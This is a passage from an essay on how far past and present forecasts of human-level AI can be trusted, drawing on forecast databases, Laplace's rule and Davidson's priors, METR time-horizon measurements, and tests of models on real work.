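In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined whether later forecasters resembled those who had failed. They used a database commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. Two researchers had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

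Of the 62 forecasts by experts, 21 (34 percent) had a lead time of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The joke that AI is always twenty years away therefore has some basis, though most forecasters gave a different answer. Armstrong and Sotala were more troubled by how closely the two groups' lead times matched, which suggested that the experts were not drawing on any special knowledge. The lead times of the 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasts might well suffer from the same biases.

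That conclusion is weaker than it looks. A forecast of twenty years may eventually be right, so a correct forecast can have the same lead time as a wrong one. The 15 failures also seem to be among the 95 forecasts, in which case Armstrong was partly comparing a group with itself. And among the forecasts made in 2026, the panel's median of 2050 has the typical lead time, at 24 years. If we distrusted forecasts because their lead times resembled those of the failures, we would distrust the most cautious one but not Kokotajlo's.

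The experts' disagreement with one another is better evidence that their forecasts are unreliable. Their dates were often fifty years apart. If one expert says 2020 and another says 2070, at least one is off by 25 years or more, whenever the machine arrives. The same argument applies in 2026, when serious forecasters differ by more than two decades.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason to expect bad forecasts of AI timelines from anyone. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do the same task repeatedly, can break it into parts, and quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but Simon had to wait ten years for the result of his chess prediction and had little chance to practice. Forecasting AI timelines clearly met only one of the psychologists' favorable conditions, which is that people expect some errors.

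Another difficulty is that progress can come from grind, meaning hard work and money, or from insight, meaning a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, but rarely extremely late, even though making them takes much creative work. For insight, Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved. Forecasters who assume that human-level AI needs only grind therefore have to show that no new idea is missing, and many skipped this step. McCarthy had refused to name a date because he thought that AI still needed its Einsteins.

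Armstrong and Sotala recommended much more uncertainty about any AI forecast, which is different from recommending later dates. A forecaster who expects human-level machine intelligence between 2035 and 2045 might respond by widening the range to 2028–2080. The wider range gives more weight to a much later arrival, but also to arrival in 2029. People who cite the early failures as a reason to relax are considering only the possibility of a later arrival.

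Muehlhauser doubts that the database can support strong conclusions. Of the 65 forecasts by individuals that he examined, about 70 percent came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, who made five; a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s; and interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that the institute behind the database had created. Researchers who had searched in other circles might have found different forecasts. The founders' famous failures also make up so little of the collection that its overall patterns are weak evidence about them.

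### The quiet years after 1973

The searchers found only three forecasts by individuals from between 1971 and 1992, and Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between the poll of 1972 and one in 2005. This sparse record gives little support to the idea that experts have promised human-level machines in every decade since the Dartmouth workshop, and that a present forecast is therefore the latest in a long run of false alarms.

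AI attracted plenty of excitement in the 1980s. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States formed a research consortium in response. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about expert systems, which companies wanted for narrow commercial tasks. Investors who lost money on these systems had good reason to distrust the people selling them, but they had not seen another forecast of human-level machine intelligence fail.

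Those urging restraint were often researchers who remembered the 1960s. In 1982, Patrick Winston of MIT recalled that researchers had found themselves exaggerating more and more when money was scarce, and he feared that a new fad would end in disappointment. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel where the AI researcher Drew McDermott asked his colleagues to prevent one by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

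The lesson took time to spread. Danny Hillis remembered the MIT laboratory being in "explosive growth" when he was a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the early demonstrations had turned out to be no more than simple demonstrations.

The years when AI researchers published few predictions weaken the case for discounting present forecasts. They leave fewer failed predictions to count, and they suggest that AI researchers can learn from failure, which makes later researchers less like Simon. But the silence is only modest evidence that researchers changed their minds, because people who have embarrassed themselves in public may keep their hopes and stop publishing them.

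### How much one failure should count

Some invented figures help to show how large the discount should be. Say that experts in a field are either reliable, in which case 70 percent of their forecasts come true, or unreliable, in which case 10 percent do. You can't tell which, so you give each possibility even odds. The chance that their next forecast is right is then

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

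Now one of their forecasts fails. Reliable experts fail 30 percent of the time and unreliable ones 90 percent, so the failure is three times as likely if they are unreliable. The odds of their being reliable drop from 1 to 1 to 1 to 3, which is a 25 percent chance. For the next forecast, that gives

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25

Each further failure divides the odds by three again, provided that it is independent of the others.

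| Independent failures | Chance that the experts are reliable | Chance that the next forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 10% |

The first failure lowers the figure in the last column by as much as the next four failures combined. After that, the figure can barely fall any further, because even unreliable experts are right 10% of the time.

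It therefore matters a good deal whether the early failures count as one independent failure or five. Simon and Newell prepared the 1957 address together. Minsky worked elsewhere, but he looked at the same few programs and trusted the same symbolic methods. If all three were bound to be right or wrong together, their failures count as one, and the chance that the next forecast is right is 25 percent instead of 12. Good's failure is more likely to be independent, since he reasoned from evolution and the cost of hardware. But his several dates were revisions of a single opinion, so they should not be counted separately. Two independent failures, or perhaps three, seems a fairer count than five.

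The calculation also assumes that experts in 2026 are the same kind of expert as Simon. If you give that assumption a 50 percent chance, and would keep your original 40 percent if it were false, then even five independent failures lower your estimate only to about 25 percent, halfway between 10 and 40. In this example, doubting the resemblance shrinks the discount as much as counting one failure instead of five.

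### False alarms

A household whose smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast will rightly learn to ignore it. The false alarms are evidence that the alarm is unreliable, but they don't make a fire less likely. The chance of a fire tonight is the same as in a similar house with no alarm.

Simon's mistake about 1980 is a reason to trust Simon less, and perhaps people like him, but it doesn't show that human-level machine intelligence will never be built. Someone who discounts the forecasters completely is left where they would have been without any forecast, and still has to estimate the probability some other way.

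One place to look is the bare history of the attempt. Each year in which researchers try to build a human-level machine and don't succeed is some evidence that the job is hard, whether or not anyone had predicted success for that year. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this, where we know only how many attempts have failed. It treats every possible success rate, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely at the start. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is

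*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 70 failures by 2026. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success in the next ten years is then 10/81, or about 12 percent.

The rule would have given a quite different forecast in 1966, when ten years of failure implied a 20/31, or 65 percent, chance of human-level machine intelligence by 1986. Someone who had never heard of Simon or Minsky could have reached that forecast from the arithmetic alone.

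### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains that Laplace's rule starts with an implausibly high chance of success for a hugely ambitious project. The rule gives a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of what counts as one attempt. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within the first ten years rises to 99 percent.

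Davidson, who wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, keeps the idea of repeated attempts but chooses a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1 in *N*, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* failed ones becomes

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. Other starting points give very different results.

| Chance of success in the first year | In 1966, chance of success by 1986 | In 2026, chance of success by 2036 |
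|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 65% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1% |

To choose a starting point, Davidson used reference classes, this time of technologies instead of forecasts. One class was ambitious but feasible goals pursued by a serious scientific field. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, which for AI would mean 2031 if the work began in 1956. All 11 succeeded, so the list leaves out unfinished projects and probably understates how long such goals take. Another class was technologies that transform work as thoroughly as AGI would, which seem to appear less than once a century. Davidson considered all of these arguments fairly weak, and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

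The choice of starting probability determines how much anyone should learn from the failure so far. Under Laplace's rule, 70 years without success lower the chance of success in the following year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. For someone who started at 1 in 300, and so never expected quick success, the same 70 years lower it only to 1 in 370. Davidson therefore concluded that the failure to build AGI "is not strong evidence" for a low chance by 2036. In his framework, anyone who puts that chance below about 5 percent must have believed before research began that building AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

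Calendar years may be the wrong unit, however, because far more people work on AI now than in 1966, with far more computing power. When Davidson counted researchers' working time instead, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 percent to 8 percent. When he counted computing power, it rose to 15 percent. He then combined the approaches, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

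Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors*, a visual guide to the study, describes each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. A commenter on the guide's LessWrong version, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The objection has some force, but the starting probability can be stated for a longer period. Estimating the chance of success in the first twenty years is hard but not meaningless, and that estimate determines the chance for any shorter trial.

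Davidson chose the more serious limitation himself. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports of how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. That person wouldn't know what the programs of 2026 can do. The 8 percent is a starting point for people who distrust the forecasters, and they would still have to adjust it for developments in AI itself.

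### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Any discount for past overestimates must also account for underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Todd himself underestimated progress in a March 2025 article, even though critics of the article accused him of believing company hype.

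Matthews draws a similar lesson in *The AI people have been right a lot*. As a journalist in 2015, he dismissed people who expected AI to become enormously important, partly because mainstream institutions weren't worried and partly because he distrusted anything that resembled futurism. Eleven years later, he calls that a mistake. He credits two forecasters from the same circles, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, with very accurate predictions for 2025. Their main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. Another, Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and actual investment was on course to reach $650 to $700 billion.

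Matthews has in effect changed his reference class. He now judges a forecast by the record of the community it comes from, whereas someone citing Simon judges it by the record of forecasts about the subject. This is an imperfect solution because he chose the community after seeing that it had done well. He also acknowledges that the Extropians, futurists of an earlier generation, have a poor record. Some of the 1990s futurists in the database had met on the Extropians' mailing list.

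Not all recent forecasts have been too slow. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked a scenario that Kokotajlo and others had published the year before. It found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75. At 65 percent, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. The scenario was too fast, as Simon's forecast was, but by far less. By November, Lifland and colleagues had used an estimate from the evaluation group METR to calculate that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

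A forecaster's record is among the few things an outsider can check, so *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes too far in claiming, about people who were slow to shorten their timelines, that "Past predictive failures are not what is important." But the recent record mostly concerns forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and investment a year or two ahead. It is good evidence against automatically moving every AI forecast later, and much weaker evidence that anyone can predict when human-level machine intelligence will arrive.

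The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 will be a more demanding test. If 2028 begins without one, and nobody has deliberately slowed progress, critics will be able to cite the present forecasters' own failure instead of having to argue that those forecasters resemble Simon.

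## Whether present forecasts have evidence the early ones lacked

Simon had a few programs to reason from, while forecasters in 2026 have years of test results. Discounting their forecasts because he was wrong assumes that the evidence is similar. Still, even a large collection of test results can be a poor basis for predicting a date.

*Empirical grounding* is the support a forecast gets from quantities that people have measured and tracked, and whose earlier extrapolations they have checked. Suppose engineers have 2,000 meters of a tunnel left to dig and say they will break through in 100 weeks. Their forecast is well grounded if it passes five tests:

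- They have measured something relevant, such as the meters dug.
- They have measured it for long enough to see a trend, such as 20 meters a week.
- They have made earlier forecasts from that trend and compared them with what happened.
- They get feedback soon enough to correct their mistakes.
- They can defend their assumption that the rock ahead is like the rock behind.

The engineers' assumption that they won't hit harder rock is a *bridging premise*, which connects what people have measured to what they want to know. If the engineers hit granite, they will be late even if they do everything else well. In AI, a bridging premise might connect test scores to human-level machine intelligence.

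### What the founders had to go on

"An objective basis is lacking at present," Michie wrote in 1973 about predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop.

Michie came close to proposing a measure when he suggested that researchers could judge whether AI was feasible by trying to build a small working model with seven abilities. The model would form an internal picture of its surroundings, use it to plan, look around while carrying out its plans, recover from errors, cope with messy situations, accept new goals, and learn from its successes and failures. He gave the Apollo guidance computer a significant mark for only one of these, looking around. By 1973 each ability existed in some experimental program, and a few programs had most of them.

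A yearly score out of seven would have been crude, but it might have shown a trend in the field's progress. Nobody seems to have kept such a score. Michie also left open how long it would take to get from a working model to near-human performance, which a forecaster would have needed to know.

Simon had some measurements, such as the Logic Theorist's success rate, but these described one program at one time. By 1957, he and Newell had been able to check only one short-term forecast, about how many theorems the program would prove, and it was too optimistic.

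Simon argued that people handle vague problems with the same kinds of rules of thumb they use on definite ones, and he had listened to people think aloud to find out what those rules were. This is more than many forecasters have offered. But those people were solving logic problems, so what they said was weak evidence about how people handle vague problems, such as an executive drafting a sick-leave policy.

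Good based his estimates on costs and the history of evolution. Nobody had built a machine as intelligent as a lizard, so he had to guess what one would cost. He explicitly assumed that evolution's timetable is a guide to the difficulty of engineering, but he had no way to test this.

The best measurements of the period came from chess. By 1974 McCarthy could cite tournament ratings for the leading programs, which had hardly risen in several years. This measured trend made him less willing to name a date.

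### Why feedback matters

The psychologist James Shanteau studied why some experts have much better judgment than others. Armstrong and colleagues, who reproduce his list of conditions, say his main finding is that the task matters more than the expert. Experts tend to do better when they have practice and quick feedback, when the problem divides into parts, when they judge things rather than behavior, when those things stay the same, and when they agree on what they are looking at. Feedback is especially important because performance drops sharply without it.

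If a forecaster makes 50 predictions about the coming year, is 80 percent sure of each, and only 30 come true, he learns that he was right 60 percent of the time and can adjust. Simon's 1957 predictions were not due until 1967, so when he made his much bolder forecast in 1960, he had learned almost nothing from them about his own judgment.

Forecasting the arrival of human-level machine intelligence meets almost none of these conditions, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest some remedies. Forecasters can break the problem into parts, or build a simple explicit model and use its forecast, which is often better than the judgment of the expert who designed the model. They can also make near-term predictions along the way. Present forecasters do all of this more than the founders did, mainly because they have more to measure.

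### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and their *loss* is a number that measures how badly they do it. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power. If *L* is the loss and *C* the computing power, the curve was roughly

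*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11 percent, to 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, of its previous value. Such regularities are called scaling laws. OpenAI later used one to accurately predict the loss of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Such a forecast does very well on the first four tests. But one can't tell from an 11 percent lower loss whether a model can now debug a program or settle a grievance, so predicting human-level machine intelligence from loss requires a large further inference. Forecasters wanted a measure more closely related to the work people do.

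### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The AI itself usually takes much less time. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI model's time horizon. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of each task is the average time taken by those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

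Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours, and each doubling of a task's length halves its odds of success. For a task of length *t* and a horizon *h*, the chance of success is then

*h* / (*h* + *t*)

A model might succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would then be half an hour, a quarter of the 50 percent horizon that people usually quote. The rate of decline in this example is invented, but real horizons also shrink when the required success rate rises.

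In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the measurements in January with a larger set of tasks and got the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, although it reused the old estimates for the earliest models. By November the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR could check.

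These figures allow a rough test of the earlier trend. In the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, a 50-minute horizon that doubled every seven months would have grown to about six hours, less than a quarter of what METR found. But METR had also noticed in 2025 that the doubling time might have shortened to four months. At that rate, five doublings would have brought the horizon to 26.7 hours, almost exactly the new figure. The match is partly luck, since METR had changed the tasks and nobody knew in 2025 which rate to trust. Still, the cautious forecast from METR's graph was too low, unlike Simon's predictions, which were too high even when read cautiously.

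One criticism of these measurements, that the human times are uncertain, matters less than it seems to. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the recent pace that amounts to just over four months of progress. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the analysis did not test.

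Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but not the progress since March 2025, which came at task lengths where difficulty rises fairly steadily.

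The most serious problem is that METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older task set, which had few tasks that long. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the statistical range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks take a lot of work to create, because someone has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes. Present forecasts could therefore lose some of their evidence as models improve.

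### How well people predicted recent progress

A trend is more useful if people who rely on it predict well. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025.

| Subject | Latest value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
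| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well, except in cybersecurity, where they greatly underestimated them. They were worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory, expecting about half the revenue that the companies achieved and more than three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but even a forecast that the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would triple would have been too low, at $19.2 billion.

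Most respondents had heard of the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of its organizer, the AI Digest, so they were not typical of the public. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet those who did forecast the year about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. A forecaster can therefore be very good at predicting next year's scores and still be badly wrong about human-level machine intelligence. Those who expected the machines sooner tended to predict higher scores, but people can also agree about the scores and disagree about how much they mean. Epoch AI calls this disagreement a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

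Earlier forecasters made larger errors, mostly by underestimating progress. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 percent, and the actual score was 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved this in July 2025. AI researchers also moved their longer-range forecasts earlier. Those surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and those surveyed a year later gave the same chance by 2047.

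Some forecasters now correct themselves within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a middle 60 percent range of 15 to 40 hours. On March 5, she called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because the best measured horizon had already risen from about five hours to 12. In November, the measured horizon was 27 hours on METR's new tasks, which makes her original forecast look quite good. Cotra got more feedback in ten months than Simon got in ten years, although the change of tasks makes the comparison between her forecast and the November result loose.

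### From software tasks to human-level intelligence

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, machines would be able to do year-long software tasks in the autumn of 2028. At the old rate of seven months, they would get there in the middle of 2030. Treating either date as a forecast of human-level machine intelligence requires assuming that a machine that can do such tasks can also do essentially all other intellectual work.

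This assumption often goes unnoticed. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an expert who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed, and uses Moore's law to find the date. The law makes the forecast look like a calculation, but the date still depends on the expert's opinion that the chosen speed is enough. Time horizons can lead to the same mistake. According to *Against the METR graph*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace much of the world's office staff, which the graph doesn't measure.

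METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's daily work, because its human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee, while experienced staff already know it. The tasks also come mainly from software and related fields, and they have clear goals that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and success that is harder to define. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

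A gap of that size need not mean a long delay. If the time horizon for some kind of work is 1,000 times shorter than for software but grows at the same rate, it is ten doublings behind, or three years at the recent pace. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for other activities, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similar, though the levels differed and much of the data was weaker. The bridging premise therefore depends mainly on whether other abilities keep pace with software's rate of improvement or fall further behind.

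There is good reason to fear that AI is improving more slowly at tasks whose answers are hard to check. Companies have achieved much of the recent progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training procedure rewards the right ones. This works best when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

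METR's November tests included some work that calls for judgment. The models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the low scores in November are not evidence that progress on such tasks has stopped.

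### Tests on real work

Epoch AI's staff have tested models on their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why standard tests make AI look more useful than it is. Test designers often choose questions to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. They favor work that is easy to grade. And companies sometimes train models to do well on the tests.

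In November 2026, none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded the results by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of standard tests. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

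A month earlier, the best models had averaged 65 percent in the same series of tests. If the grading was comparable, the leading score rose 17 points in a month, to 82 percent. However, Bar-Hillel warned that the last fifth of a job can take most of the effort, and his warning applies to this score. Work that misses the main finding of a study is not useful, even if four-fifths of it is correct.

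OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work on their own. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The 46 percent figure suggests that the agents have an even chance of completing tasks of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

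The gap is larger if the work has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' data with time horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about the level and speed of progress.

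His comparison isn't entirely fair, because the long horizons are estimates from an index rather than METR's own measurements. Researchers may also give an agent tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses, while METR chooses tasks it has reason to think are possible. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, the delay would be only about 18 months at the recent pace. Naam's claim that the gap grew between June and October is more damaging, because a gap that keeps growing would invalidate the bridging premise. But that trend rests on only a few months of data from one company, and the revenue figures suggest that customers found AI useful sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

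Rising task length clearly differs from the founders' first steps in one respect. The founders had early successes on short problems and assumed that longer ones would follow. METR has since measured AI succeeding at longer software tasks, through five doublings in length since March 2025, and the pace has increased. Predictions that AI would stall at the next task length have been wrong several times in a row.

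Dreyfus's objection, that progress can be real but in the wrong direction, is harder to answer. Models could in principle master year-long programming projects and still choose poor research questions or misread what a client wants. The results on real work make this outcome plausible for the next few years. I don't think it is the most likely one, because scores on that work are rising too, but nobody has tracked them long enough to extrapolate with much confidence.

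### Effort and insight

A forecast from a trend also assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. That assumption is safer when progress depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call grind, or sustained effort, than when it depends on insight. Moore's law is their best example of grind, because the work of many engineers averages out to a steady rate. Their example of insight in 2014 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They thought that if building AI was as hard as that, forecasts of its date should have much wider margins.

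AI has since proved major theorems, including VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. Their point about forecasting could still be right, since a problem can be solved without anyone having predicted when, but the distinction now gives pessimists less support. McCarthy thought AI had to wait for its Einsteins. If machines can now supply some of the ideas, a missing idea is a less reliable reason to expect a long wait, because companies can buy more machine effort and may get more insight from it.

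Mathematics is a favorable case, however, because a computer can check a proof. A new idea about how to build AI usually has to be tested in experiments that use expensive computing power, so it matters how well a machine chooses which ideas to try. The models still seem weak at this, judging by the habits Epoch AI's staff observed in them, such as reusing existing ideas.

Trends can also continue when they depend on new ideas. Time horizons have kept rising since 2019, even though researchers had to invent new training methods along the way, on no set schedule. When many people look for many small ideas, they can find them at a steady rate, as they did with chips. The timing of a single indispensable idea that nobody has had yet would not average out in this way, and no one has shown whether such an idea is missing.

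A forecast with better evidence isn't necessarily more accurate. The 1972 poll fails all five tests, yet its median of 2022 was closer than any date Simon or Good predicted, probably because many of its participants were cautious and perhaps because they were lucky. The tests are a guide to how much confidence a forecast deserves before anyone knows the outcome.

| Test | Simon, 1957–1960 | Good, 1959–1970 | Poll of 1972 | Forecast from time horizons, 2026 |
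|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Partly: results of single programs | Partly: costs, mostly guessed | No | Yes: length of software tasks |
| Trend over time | No | No | No | Yes, since 2019 |
| Earlier extrapolations checked | One, which was too optimistic | No | No | Yes; the long-run trend was too slow |
| Feedback to the forecaster | After ten years or more | After sixteen years or more | None | Within months |
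| Defended bridging premise | Argued but not tested | Argued but not tested | None stated | Partly tested, with mixed results |
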